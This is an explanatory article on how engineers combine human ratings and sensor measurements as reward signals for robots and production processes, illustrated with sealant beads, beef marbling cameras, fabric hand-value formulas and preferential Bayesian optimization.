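# Weighting human ratings against sensor measurements when machines learn physical tasks

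## Ratings, measurements and how a learning machine uses them

Robots and production processes can improve by trial and error, as long as something scores each attempt. For physical work, the scores come from instruments, which measure properties such as width, force or time, and from people, who judge properties such as finish, feel or comfort. Engineers who have both kinds of score must decide how much each should count, and they disagree about it.

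In an invented example of the problem, a robot on a vehicle assembly line lays three beads of sealant, each along the edge of a window. A laser scanner measures each bead, and the factory records its width error, the difference in millimetres between the measured width and the specified one. Several inspectors then rate the bead's appearance from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and the factory takes the mean. A bead with a width error above 0.5 mm fails however good it looks. Such a measured bound is called an acceptance limit.

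| Bead | Width error | Mean rating | Within the 0.5 mm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 mm | 3.0 | yes |
| B | 0.3 mm | 4.2 | yes |
| C | 0.7 mm | 4.8 | no |

Width error ranks the beads A, B, C from best to worst, and the inspectors' ratings reverse that order. The factory has to reject bead C, which the inspectors like best.

The numbers are made up, but the equipment is ordinary. The trade report *Sealing bead inspection system relies on laser profile sensor* describes a product that measures the height and width of the bead on vehicle glass with a sensor mounted directly behind the nozzle. In aircraft assembly, inspecting the sealant's profile is the final quality check, according to *Automated high-resolution 3D inspection methods for sealant applications in aerospace* (Qiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

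The bead's true quality is whatever the users of the result care about. Here, the car's owner wants a window that keeps the rain out and looks neat. The width and the rating in the table each capture only part of that.

### What the learner does with a reward

The learner is the robot's control program, which changes its behaviour to raise its reward. The reward is a number assigned to each attempt, or a ranking used in place of a number. The learner has access to true quality only through the reward. If the reward depends on width error alone, the learner moves towards beads like A, and if it depends on ratings alone, towards beads like C.

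In reinforcement learning, the learner takes an action, receives a reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, point out that a good reward is hard to write by hand. A drone's reward might penalize collisions and add reward for staying on a planned path. When an obstacle is on the path, the two terms conflict and the drone may do something unsafe.

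Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts. Piovarči, Foshey and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Control of Direct Ink Writing via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a machine similar to the sealant robot, a syringe that deposits paste along a path. The controller adjusts the nozzle's speed and sideways position. Its reward rises with material inside the target shape and falls with material outside it. Training took four million observations, which would have meant tens of thousands of prints on the machine itself, so they trained the controller in simulation and then moved it to a real printer. A simulator can compute the shape of the bead in every attempt, but a panel of inspectors could not rate that many. Engineers who want human judgement in such a system therefore usually train a reward model, which learns to imitate a limited set of human ratings and then scores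 the remaining attempts.

Bayesian optimization is the usual alternative when no good simulator exists and each trial uses up material and takes hours. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one, so it needs few trials. The model is typically a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. It gives a predicted score and a standard deviation for any combination of settings, tried or untried. The standard deviation is small near past trials and large far from them. Li, Rubín de Celis Leal and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid Bayesian optimisation for synthesis of short polymer fiber materials*, liken the method to an experimenter's "educated guess" that improves with each result. Their process had 162 possible combinations of settings, and they allowed 20 trials per run. In one run, the fourteenth trial came within 5%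 of the target length and diameter. For another target, a very thin fibre, no trial came close.

Choosing the next trial means trading a high prediction against a large uncertainty. Li and colleagues use a rule named expected improvement:

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), with Z = (μ − f*) / σ

Here μ is the predicted score, σ its standard deviation, f* the best score so far, and Φ and φ the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. Suppose the robot has made only beads A and B and the reward is the rating, so f* is 4.2. For a setting close to B's, the model predicts 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.11. For a setting far from both, it predicts 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives an expected improvement of 0.23. The optimizer therefore tries the distant setting, which might produce a bead like C.

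The method works less well as the number of control variables grows. Li and colleagues found that having more than ten was a challenge for the algorithms of 2017, and *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (Kiroirwal, Pfrommer and Beyerer, 2026) still describes the method's performance as often limited on processes with many variables and several stages.

### Forms of rating

A rating is a person's judgement of an attempt, and its form determines what the learner can learn from it. A score such as 4.2 places a bead on an absolute scale and shows how far it is from the others. A pass or fail still judges each bead against an absolute standard, but it doesn't show how far apart the beads are. If inspectors pass everything above 3.5, the learner can't distinguish bead B from bead C. In a pairwise comparison, the inspector says which of two beads is better, or that they cannot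 tell. From "C over B" and "B over A", the learner gets the order of the three beads but not whether any of them is good.

An answer with two options carries at most one bit of information, and a five-point score carries at most about 2.3 bits. Real scores carry less because people use some scores more than others and rate inconsistently. Wu and colleagues note that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1, but a reward model that treats scores as unrelated classes penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. They therefore train their model to treat scores as both classes and numbers, though they tested this only on computer-generated ratings.

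White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had 20 people train simulated robots both by rating clips one or two seconds long and by comparing them. Participants made about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and most found comparing more demanding. The ratings in that test had only two classes, pass or fail, so the speed advantage may shrink on a finer scale. On one simulated task, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, but this is at most weak evidence because one researcher supplied all the ratings and each setting had only three runs.

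Comparisons have an advantage early in a search, when nobody yet knows how good or bad the product can get. An inspector who gives the first decent bead a 5 has no higher score left for a better one. Li and colleagues chose comparisons for this reason. Their experimenter compared images of each new batch of fibres with a few earlier batches picked at random, answering "better", "worse" or "difficult to tell". The number of comparisons rises by one each time the number of earlier trials doubles, so the twentieth trial needs five. A statistical model turns these choices into a score for each batch. Bayesian optimization that learns from such choices instead of numerical scores is called preferential Bayesian optimization.

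People can also correct a robot mid-task or demonstrate the task themselves. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found all these forms of feedback among 20 studies of robots learning from people. The system has to convert each form into a reward before the learner can use it.

### Random error and bias

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. The JCGM uses "bias" to mean an estimate of systematic error, but most people use the word for the systematic error itself.

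Instruments have both random error and bias. Metrology News' *Inline Dual Sensor* describes how red laser light breaks up into speckle on shiny surfaces such as windows and glossy paint, which makes readings scatter. This error is random, and blue lasers reduce it by a factor of two to three. If the scanner's mount slips so that every bead reads 0.2 mm too wide, the error is bias, and a machine rewarded for matching a target width on that scanner will learn to make every bead 0.2 mm too narrow.

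People also show both scatter and bias. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), reports that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their answers differed by 71% on average. An inspector with similar scatter might give bead B a 5 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday. An inspector who marks every thick bead up by half a point because it looks more substantial has a bias.

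Averaging ratings reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. If four inspectors err independently, the mean of their ratings has half the random error of a single rating, because random error falls with the square root of the number of ratings. Bias is also harder to find. Kahneman and colleagues compare the situation to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the spread of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not. A factory can measure its inspectors' random error by showing them the same bead twice, but to measure their bias it needs to know the right answer. For width, it can scan a reference piece of known size, but there is no comparable reference bead for beauty.

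The process itself also varies, which adds to any error in the ratings or measurements. When Piovarči and colleagues printed the same shape nine times, the width of the deposited material had a standard deviation of 175 microns, and the machine's positioning explained only 10 microns of that. If the sealant robot varied as much, chance alone could produce most of the 0.2 mm difference between beads A and B, and ranking the settings would require several beads per setting even with a perfect scanner.

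### Cost, delay, density and coverage

Sensor readings are usually cheaper and faster than human ratings. Once a factory has installed a scanner, each further reading costs almost nothing and arrives while the robot is still moving, whereas inspectors must be paid and need time to look. But *Advanced Manufacturing Configuration by Sample-efficient Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2022) notes that checking quality in some manufacturing takes slow or destructive measurements, whose cost limits the number of trials. Measuring the polymer fibres was also more laborious than rating them. Li and colleagues took at least 50 length and diameter readings per image where they could find enough fibres, but judged quality with a few side-by-side comparisons.

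Human ratings and sensor measurements usually differ most in density, the number of scores per unit of work. In a test of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window, or one comparison for every 500 steps the robot took. A rough hand-written reward covered the rest.

Piovarči and colleagues measured how much sparse, late scores can hurt a learned printing controller. A runny paste takes about 15 seconds to settle, but the camera near the nozzle moves past any given spot in less than nine. A real printer can therefore either score each step immediately, ignoring the settling, or wait and score the finished print. In simulation, they could also compute a reward at every step from the whole printing bed, including material the camera had already passed. Relative to standard printing, this full reward improved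 accuracy by 12.7 on their scale and the immediate reward improved it by 9.2, while a single score at the end of each print reduced it by 22.3. An inspector who rates a finished bead also provides a single end-of-run score. This disadvantage is specific to step-by-step control, because Bayesian optimization needs only one score per trial.

People more often have the advantage in coverage. The scanner in the example measures width but cannot detect a bubble or a smear. Even for geometry, Vision Systems Design's *3D machine vision* explains that two-dimensional systems can measure a bead's position and width but not its cross-section, so they cannot verify how much material the nozzle has dispensed. In *Sensation, Perception and Surface Properties*, Bergman (2026) similarly criticises average roughness, the standard figure for a machined surface, for giving limited insight into gloss and texture.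 An inspector looks at the whole bead and can object to a defect that nobody thought of when choosing the sensors.

### Two reasons for asking a person

Sometimes the quality is physical but no available sensor measures it. The fibre-makers, for example, wanted batches free of debris and tangles. Whether a batch contains debris doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a rater can be wrong about it, a second rater can check the first, and a better instrument could one day replace both.

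In other cases the quality is itself a human response, such as comfort or beauty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which describes a questionnaire about how reliable people find a chatbot's answers, explains that a person's own impression does not estimate an outside quantity on which observers could converge. A second rater therefore cannot supply it, and agreement between raters does not test its accuracy. Coroiu and colleagues measured both sorts of quality in a virtual-reality experiment with a robot moving near people. They measured physical safety by the time left before a collision and felt safety with a questionnaire. Feedback that people gave without being asked matched felt safety more closely than feedback the system prompted them for, so the method of asking affects the answer even where the person is the only authority.

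Instruments are still useful when the quality is a human response. *New Directions* (Pointer, 2003), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes "soft metrology", which builds models that predict human responses from physical measurements, such as perceived lightness from luminance. A factory with a good model doesn't need to run more human panels, which are slow, and instruments are more stable and repeatable than people. But the model has to start from human data. Bergman observes that what people perceive as quality differs between individuals and changes over time, so the model can also go out of date.

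The inspectors' single rating for a bead may mix both reasons. Part of bead C's 4.8 could reflect the absence of bubbles, a physical fact that the scanner misses, and part could reflect a liking for thick, glossy beads. Where the rating reflects their taste, the inspectors are judging on behalf of the car's owner, who may not share it.

### Four views and where they part

There are four main views on how the two signals should share the reward.

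- Instruments should set the reward, because their readings are plentiful and repeatable and an engineer can check them against a standard.
- Human judgement should set the reward, because people respond to the whole result and a measurement covers only the part that someone chose to measure.
- One score should combine the two, with a weight w on ratings and 1 − w on measurements; Li and colleagues gave a third each to length, diameter and judged quality, which makes w one third.
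- Each signal should have a separate job, for instance with measurements deciding which beads are acceptable and ratings ranking those that remain.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the right value of w, if there is one, depends on them. The views differ on how consistent raters are, and on how much rater calibration can help by estimating and correcting the differences in their strictness and consistency. They also differ on drift, a change over time in how an inspector or a scanner scores the same bead. Another dispute is over cases like bead C, where a high rating and a bad measurement might mean that the inspectors missed a fault or that the width specification is a poor guide to what owners want. The views also differ on gaming, which means raising a signal without raising the true quality behind it. A learner might find it easier to game the inspectors' ratings than the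 scanner's measurements, or the reverse.

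## The case for letting instruments set the reward

Engineers who want instruments to set the reward still want people to decide what good work is, but to do so once, before training starts, and write it down as a specification that sensors can check. For the sealant robot, engineers, inspectors and perhaps some car owners would agree on a width, a height and a tolerance for each. The robot would then train on the scanner's measurements alone, and the inspectors would come back only when someone wanted to change the specification.

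Repeatability is the most familiar reason for letting instruments set the reward. In American meat plants, graders from the US Department of Agriculture judge beef partly by its marbling, the flecks of fat inside the muscle, and cameras now help them. Moore, Bass and colleagues (2010), in *Establishing an appropriate mode of comparison for measuring the performance*, had a camera score about 260 carcasses three times each. Differences between carcasses accounted for at least 99.8% of the variation in the scores, and the camera's inconsistency for the rest. They also had three experts independently score 2,310 carcasses. For 95% of the carcasses, the experts' scores were within 96 units of each other, on a scale where 100 units make a whole degree of marbling. The comparison favours the camera somewhat, because it compares repeat readings from one device with scores from different people.

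Sensors can also give frequent rewards without taking up a person's time. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, trained a robot arm to polish and gave it a reward at each of 250,000 steps in eight hours. At 14 ratings a minute, the pace of the volunteers in White and colleagues' experiment, one person would need about 300 hours to score those steps. Frequent feedback is most valuable where errors build up, because a score for the finished work comes too late to correct the early ones. In wire-arc additive manufacturing, a robot builds a metal part by laying weld beads in layers, and *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control* (2026) points out that a badly shaped bead can spoil the layers above it.

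The remaining argument for instruments is traceability. A factory can check its scanner against a gauge of known width, and a calibration laboratory can check the gauge against a national standard of length. If the robot's reward looks wrong, an engineer can work back through these checks to find the fault, but an inspector's rating of 4 out of 5 has no comparable series of checks.

### Turning a judgement into a measurement

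Width already has a unit, but marbling and softness don't. To measure them, engineers first have to fit an instrument to people's judgements. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Instrument Approval Process* (2025) sets out how a manufacturer does this for a marbling camera:

1. Three experts independently score each carcass from 100 (practically devoid of marbling) to 900 (abundant), to the nearest 10. Their mean becomes the official score.
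2. The camera photographs the same carcasses at normal line speed. The trial covers at least two plants and 2,000 carcasses in each, spread over the whole range of marbling.
3. The agency ranks the carcasses by official score and puts every other one into a calibration set. The manufacturer receives the official scores for this half and fits an equation that predicts them from the images.
4. The manufacturer uses the equation to predict scores for the other half, and the agency compares the predictions with the experts' scores.
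5. The agency approves the camera if the errors are within set limits.

The error for each carcass is the camera's score minus the experts' mean. The average error must lie within 10 units of zero, and the standard deviation of the errors must not exceed 35. The agency also plots the errors against the amount of marbling and requires a slope between −0.075 and 0.075. The slope limit catches a camera that overrates lean carcasses and underrates fatty ones, which could still have an average error of zero. At the limit, the error changes by 30 units between a carcass that scores 300 and one that scores 700. In a separate repeatability test, the camera scores each of 200 stationary carcasses three times, and all three scores must fall within 20 units of their mean for 95% of the carcasses.

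If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a camera that only just meets the 35-unit limit will be wrong by more than a full degree of marbling on about one carcass in 230. Some of that error comes from the experts. If each expert had a random error of 30 units, the mean of three would have an error of 17, and the camera's own error would be about 30. The test is easier than everyday grading, though, because the agency drops any carcass on which one expert differs from the mean by 50 units or more, and these are likely to be the hardest to grade.

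An earlier camera shows how demanding the limit is. In *On-line prediction of yield grade, longissimus muscle area, preliminary yield grade* (2003), Shackelford, Wheeler and Koohmaraie fitted an equation with nine image variables to experts' marbling scores for 400 carcasses, then tested it on another 400. The equation accounted for 79% of the variation in scores in the first group and 76% in the second. Its errors in the second group had a standard deviation of 52 units, and 4.8% exceeded a full degree. Shackelford and colleagues concluded that the camera was not accurate enough to grade quality without a human grader.

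The same camera did much better on yield grade, an estimate of how much lean meat a carcass will provide. Its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the experts' yield grades, compared with 73% for the official graders, who were working at 350 to 425 carcasses an hour. Part of the gap exists because the graders use only five classes. When Shackelford and colleagues sorted the camera's predictions into the same classes, its figure fell to 81%, still above the graders' 73%. This is probably the best evidence for having experts set the standard once. They can judge a few hundred items carefully, with good light and enough time, and an instrument can then apply their standard at a speed at which people become less accurate.

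### What the instrument inherits

An instrument fitted to graders copies only some of their mistakes, because fitting an equation, like averaging ratings, reduces random error but not shared bias. Over 2,000 carcasses the experts' random errors largely cancel out, so the fitted camera can be more consistent than any of them, but it will repeat any shared bias on every carcass.

The choice of experts matters, and the beef industry had trouble agreeing on it. *Relationships of USDA camera based quality grades* reports that the USDA approved two cameras in 2006 after testing them against an expert panel. In the plants, the cameras then gave marbling scores so much lower than the USDA's own field graders did that companies did not adopt them. After comparing grades on more than 400,000 carcasses, the agency moved the cameras' grade boundaries to match the field graders. Some people in the industry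 saw this as lowering standards.

The beef industry commissioned a study on whether the change had done harm. Trained tasters rated steaks from 718 carcasses, and both sets of boundaries separated better steaks from worse ones about equally well. Camera-measured marbling accounted for 61% of the variation in the tasters' overall ratings. Nearly all the steaks with the most marbling gave a positive experience, against 15% of those with the least. In a 1984 study, marbling had accounted for 34% of the variation in overall palatability. The newer study attributes the increase partly to the cameras' precision, but the two studies used different carcasses and different tasters, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. A learner rewarded for marbling alone would still ignore much of what makes a steak good to eat.

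An instrument fitted to expert ratings also has weaker traceability than a width gauge. For *Prediction of Intramuscular Fat Content of Beef Longissimus Muscle*, Elliott, Horne and colleagues photographed 79 steaks with the most widely used grading camera and with a newer camera based on a mobile phone. The first gave marbling scores from 281 to 992 and the second from 383 to 904. The scores accounted for 66% and 53%, respectively, of the variation in chemically measured fat. Moore and colleagues found that fat content was unsuitable for validating marbling scores, so chemical measurements can't show which camera is right, and the reference remains the expert panel. A learner could therefore earn different rewards for the same work, depending on which camera scored it.

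Even so, the USDA has approved three more camera systems for grading beef. *USDA Announces Approved Instruments for Beef Grading* gives consistent, uniform grading as the reason. Cameras can drift too, and under the agency's draft *QAD 516 Procedure*, plants test their cameras and service any that fail.

### Measuring the feel of cloth

Japanese textile engineers had calibrated instruments to expert judgement decades before the beef cameras. In 1972, Sueo Kawabata of Kyoto University developed a set of machines that stretch, shear, bend, compress and rub cloth with small forces, much as a hand does. Niwa (1975), in *Hand Evaluation by Instrumentation*, describes how twenty experts from the textile industry chose standard samples for each kind of feel. Experts then graded 1,000 fabrics from 0 to 10, and a committee fitted formulas that convert mechanical properties into these grades, which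 it called hand values. Kawabata and Niwa (1980), in *Formulas KN-101 and KN-201 for the Translation of Basic Mechanical Properties*, improved the formulas and presented another that combines the separate hand values into a total.

Inoue and Niwa (2012), in *Hand Evaluation and Formability of Japanese Traditional ‘Chirimen’ Fabrics*, used the same method on the silk crepe from which tailors make kimonos. Four experienced engineers graded 139 fabrics against a standard sample, which they scored as 5. The equation for stiffness, and another for fullness in the hand, had this form:

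HV = C₀ + Σ [ Cᵢ₁ (Xᵢ − Mᵢ₁) / σᵢ₁ + Cᵢ₂ (Xᵢ² − Mᵢ₂) / σᵢ₂ ]

HV is the hand value, and Xᵢ is one of 19 measured properties or, in many cases, its logarithm. Mᵢ₁ and σᵢ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of that property over the sample fabrics, and Mᵢ₂ and σᵢ₂ are the same for its square. Each property is scored by how far it lies from that of a typical fabric. The squared term allows the hand value to rise with a property up to a point and then fall. The C's are constants fitted to the judges' grades.

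Bending properties had a multiple correlation of 0.742 with the judges' stiffness grades, so they accounted for about 55% of the variation. Thickness and weight also contributed. But the equation has 39 constants for 139 fabrics, and Inoue and Niwa don't report a test on other fabrics. An equation with so many constants can fit chance patterns in its own sample, so it is likely to be less accurate on new cloth. Shackelford and colleagues' beef equation lost three percentage points on new carcasses, even though it had far fewer variables and was fitted to nearly three times as many items.

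The fabric formulas also reflect the tastes of their judges. *Quantification and Evaluation of Human Tactile Sense Towards Fabrics* (Pan, 2007) describes a survey in which eight experts from each of Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and the United States ranked the same fabrics. The national panels agreed well on winter suit fabrics, with correlations above 0.7. On summer fabrics, the other four panels still agreed with each other, but the Japanese panel's rankings correlated negatively with theirs (−0.30 to −0.41). A learner rewarded by a formula fitted to the Japanese panel would tend to make summer cloth that the other panels disliked. *Assessment of the quality of ladies’ garment fabrics* reports that a total hand value equation fit closely within the same groups of judges, but this doesn't show that the equation would suit anyone else.

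Pan would abandon the Kawabata approach because its formula reflects Japanese preferences, and proposes a rival instrument that pulls the cloth through a ring. But a panel of Japanese experts who scored every trial by hand would push the learner toward the same preferences. The formula at least makes them explicit, so a company that sells in Australia can keep the mechanical measurements and refit the constants to Australian judges.

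### Leaving the range of the sample

A fitted equation is reliable only for products like those in its sample. 小田, 廣澤 and colleagues (2018), in *「力学量－基本風合い値変換式」からみる機能性スーツ地の特性*, a study from Kyoto's municipal industrial research institute, compared eight modern suit fabrics with the roughly 40-year-old fabrics used to fit one of the Kawabata formulas. The old fabrics had an average friction coefficient of 0.24, while the modern ones ranged from 0.14 to 0.17. After stretching, the old fabrics returned 42% of the energy on average, and the modern ones returned between 52% and 69%. Manufacturers now add polyester and elastic fibres that were less common when the experts graded the original fabrics. The old figures are averages, so some of the modern fabrics may still fall within the original range, but all eight have lower friction and return more energy than the old average.

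The Kyoto researchers also asked eight students to compare four of the fabrics, and the students' impressions didn't match the formula's hand values. This mismatch is weak evidence about the formula's range, because the students were consumers rather than textile experts and judged different qualities, such as stretchiness. To fix the formula, 小田 and colleagues suggest keeping its coefficients (the C's) and replacing the means and standard deviations with those of modern fabrics. This requires no new expert grades, but it assumes that experts would still give each property the importance they gave it 40 years ago.

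A learner can move away from its sample in an afternoon, whereas fabrics took decades. Suppose the three sealant beads in the earlier table were all too wide, and an engineer fitted a straight line to the inspectors' ratings. The rating rises with the width error, so the fitted line predicts more than 8 out of 5 for a bead 2 mm too wide. Nobody would notice this fault on a production line that makes ordinary beads. But a robot rewarded by the fitted line would learn to make beads that are much too wide, because the highest predicted scores lie outside the range where anyone has checked them.

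A camera grading carcasses in a meat plant uses an equation that had no part in producing them, so an approval test on typical carcasses is a fair guide to the equation's errors. In training, a learner uses the score to choose what to make next, and it will favour products that the equation overrates. The equation's errors can therefore be much larger in training than in the test.

Engineers can limit the problem by collecting a wide sample at the start. The USDA requires at least 50 carcasses per plant at each extreme of the marbling scale, although carcasses like these are uncommon. Engineers can also record the range of every property in the sample and withhold the reward from anything outside it. But a learner confined to that range can't discover a product better than those the experts have already seen. To let it go further, the engineers have to ask the experts to grade the new products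 and then refit the equation. The experts then have to grade more than once, but they still grade far fewer attempts than they would if they supplied the reward themselves.

### Learners trained on sensors alone

Many learning systems need no fitted equations, because their engineers choose targets that a sensor can read directly. Cramer and colleagues wanted their polishing robot to remove material evenly from a curved, 3D-printed bridge. They started from a standard relation in which the removal rate is proportional to the tool's force times its speed, so keeping both constant keeps the rate constant. They rewarded the robot for pressing with 5 newtons, moving at 0.05 metres per second and following the planned path. The robot failed only five times in eight hours of real-world training, and by the end it kept force and speed close to their targets. A simple, untuned controller still had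 about 80% of the weight in the robot's commands at that point, and the learner added a small correction.

The reward didn't include the surface finish or the amount of material removed, and Cramer and colleagues don't report either. The robot has learned to polish well only if the relation between force and material removal holds. That relation assumes that the contact area stays constant, but on a curved object it changes with the curvature. If the contact area doubled, the same force would remove material half as deeply, with no change in the reward. The assumption may be good enough for gentle polishing, and measuring the bridge before and after polishing would have shown whether it was.

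Lin, Zuliani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale closed-loop melt pool control for LPBF via policy optimization*, did examine the finished product, and their results fit this view less well. They used a printer that melts metal powder with a laser, one thin layer at a time. A sensor reads the glow of the molten metal 100,000 times a second, and a controller adjusts the laser's power to keep the reading at 80 millivolts. The researchers tuned the controller in simulation, after calibrating the simulator on a single layer from the real machine. The tuning minimized deviation from 80 millivolts, plus penalties for power outside a safe window and for rapid changes in power. For comparison, they printed parts at constant power and with a controller from an earlier study, which several of the same researchers had tuned by Bayesian optimization.

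Both controllers succeeded by the sensor's measure, cutting the average deviation from 15.6 millivolts at constant power to 6.7 with the earlier controller and 6.5 with the new one. Lin and colleagues then cut the parts open and measured their porosity, the share of the metal taken up by holes, which neither controller had been tuned to reduce. It was 0.33% at constant power, 5.52% with the earlier controller and 2.84% with the best version of the new one. Constant power stayed inside the safe window. The controllers probably increased porosity because they held the glow steady by moving the power outside that window, where the laser can leave powder unmelted or boil the metal.

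The penalty on rapid power changes also seems to have backfired. Parts printed with it swelled where each pass of the laser began. Without it, the power oscillated thousands of times a second and the swelling almost disappeared. Lin and colleagues don't yet know why, and they printed few parts, so this result needs repeating. Still, a specification can include a sensible-looking requirement that makes the product worse, and a learner that trains only on the specification cannot detect the problem.

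Supporters of instruments can fairly answer that this was a bad specification, and that an inspector would have done no better because the holes were inside the metal. Lin and colleagues needed a saw, polishing cloths and a microscope to see them. Someone rating the parts by eye might well have preferred the controlled ones, whose tips kept closer to the intended shape. On this view, the remedy is to measure more, or to forbid power outside the safe window, as Lin and colleagues suggest. A hard limit on power adds no work to each trial, but in their experiments a narrow limit left too much powder unmelted. Adding porosity to the reward would address the defect directly, but each measurement would destroy a part and take far longer than a sensor reading, which takes a hundred-thousandth of a second.

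## The case for letting human judgement set the reward

The polishing robot's reward did not account for surface finish, and the metal printer's did not account for holes. Engineers who want human judgement to set the reward expect any specification to have gaps like these. They would have an experienced worker judge which attempts are good throughout training.

De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025), in *How to Capture Human Preference*, give two reasons why a written reward falls short of an expert's judgement. Experts draw on several senses at once, and even a heavily instrumented plant doesn't record everything they notice. Much of their skill is also tacit, meaning they can use it but struggle to put it into words, let alone numbers. Someone who has laid sealant for twenty years might reject a bead at a glance and be unable to say which dimension was wrong. If so, interviewing experts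 once and writing down their answers misses part of what they know, and adding sensors doesn't recover it.

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues argued that a hand-written reward still requires an expert, who must design the reward instead of the robot's movements. They had a robot hand learn to grasp a box while a person scored some of its attempts from −1000 to 1000. A Gaussian process learned to predict the scores from the forces on the fingertips, and the system requested another score only when its prediction was too uncertain. In three trials of 150 grasps each, the person scored 6, 12 and 27 grasps. The last trial needed the most scores because a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find a new grip.

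Daniel and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand that aimed for a set total force. With this reward, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it in its original orientation. It did learn to keep the orientation from the person's scores. The person could give a tilted box a lower score without working out which forces had tilted it. But Daniel and colleagues call their hand-written reward naive, so a more careful one might have worked as well as the person's scores.

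### From choices to a score

Daniel and colleagues asked for numbers because raters can use them to express a strong preference. Most of the later experiments use pairwise comparisons, which researchers usually turn into scores with a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927.

In this model, each item i has a hidden utility gᵢ, which is how good the rater finds it on the whole. On any one look, the rater perceives gᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error. The errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The rater prefers i to j when

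gᵢ + εᵢ > gⱼ + εⱼ, which is the same as εⱼ − εᵢ < gᵢ − gⱼ

The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs, 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore √2 σ, and the chance that it falls below gᵢ − gⱼ is

P(i preferred to j) = Φ((gᵢ − gⱼ) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution. Two equally good items give a probability of one half. Fitting the model means finding utilities that make the rater's actual choices probable.

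Raters often can't tell two items apart, and a forced choice then records a guess as if it were a preference. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, let the rater say so. In their version, the rater answers "cannot tell" whenever the perceived difference is no larger than a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference. With D = gᵢ − gⱼ, the three answers have these probabilities:

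P(i better) = Φ((D − γ) / (√2 σ))

P(j better) = Φ((−D − γ) / (√2 σ))

P(cannot tell) = 1 − P(i better) − P(j better)

Erarslan and colleagues fix σ at 0.04 and let the model learn γ from the answers. The learned values for three operators of a food machine were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. Suppose an inspector with a γ of 0.04 compares two sealant beads whose utilities are 0.56 and 0.50. Then D is 0.06 and √2 σ is 0.057, so the inspector prefers the better bead with probability Φ(0.35), or 64%, and the worse one with probability Φ(−1.77), or 4%. The remaining 32% of the time, the inspector cannot tell which is better. The table also includes a pair of equally good beads and a pair whose utilities are twice as far apart.

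| Difference in utility | Better bead chosen | Cannot tell | Worse bead chosen | Better bead chosen if forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% (either bead) | 52% | 24% (the other) | 50% |
| 0.06 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 86% |
| 0.12 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 98% |

For the middle pair, a rater forced to choose would pick the worse bead 14% of the time instead of 4%. "Cannot tell" is also a useful answer, because it suggests that the two utilities are close. Erarslan and colleagues ran simulated searches on seven mathematical test functions, with a simulated rater who could not tell apart 10% to 35% of random pairs. On all seven, learning γ brought the final recommendation closer to the true optimum, on average, than fixing γ at zero. When the simulated rater always had a definite answer, an older method that ignores ties did better.

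The utilities have no unit and no natural zero. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the utilities, σ and γ together. Erarslan and colleagues can therefore fix σ. Making it four times larger or smaller had little effect on their simulated searches.

The model's error term covers random error but not bias. If an inspector likes thick beads, that preference becomes part of g, and the learner will make thick beads. A supporter of human judgement can call g a faithful record of what the inspector wants, but g is only as good as the inspector's taste.

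### One round of the search

Preferential Bayesian optimization uses this model to choose what to try next. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, set out a version that compares each new attempt with the best so far. For a sealant robot with two settings, nozzle speed and pressure, one round would go like this:

1. The optimizer fits a Gaussian process to all the choices so far, with utility as the predicted score.
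2. It picks the next settings. A common rule maximizes the expected utility of the better of the two beads, E[max(g_A, g_B)], where A is the best bead so far and B is the new one. Like expected improvement, the rule can favour uncertain settings as well as promising ones.
3. The robot lays bead B.
4. The inspector compares B with A.
5. The optimizer adds the answer to its data. If B won, it becomes the bead to beat in the next round.

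Unlike in ordinary Bayesian optimization, the uncertainty stays high even at settings the robot has tried, because the inspector has only compared the beads with each other.

How well the search works depends partly on which attempts the rater compares. In Menn and colleagues' simulations, comparing each attempt with the best so far gave better results than comparing it with the previous one or comparing two new attempts each time. Erarslan and colleagues point out that the best choice also depends on the resources needed to make and judge each item. If making an item takes few resources and judging it takes many, the robot may as well make two new ones for every comparison. If making it takes more, the rater should compare each new item with several old ones.

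A comparison doesn't show whether either bead is any good, so Menn and colleagues let the user reject an attempt if the robot crashed or the user strongly disliked the result. The optimizer then records the rejected attempt as having lost to every acceptable one. In simulation, this cut failed attempts by up to 63%.

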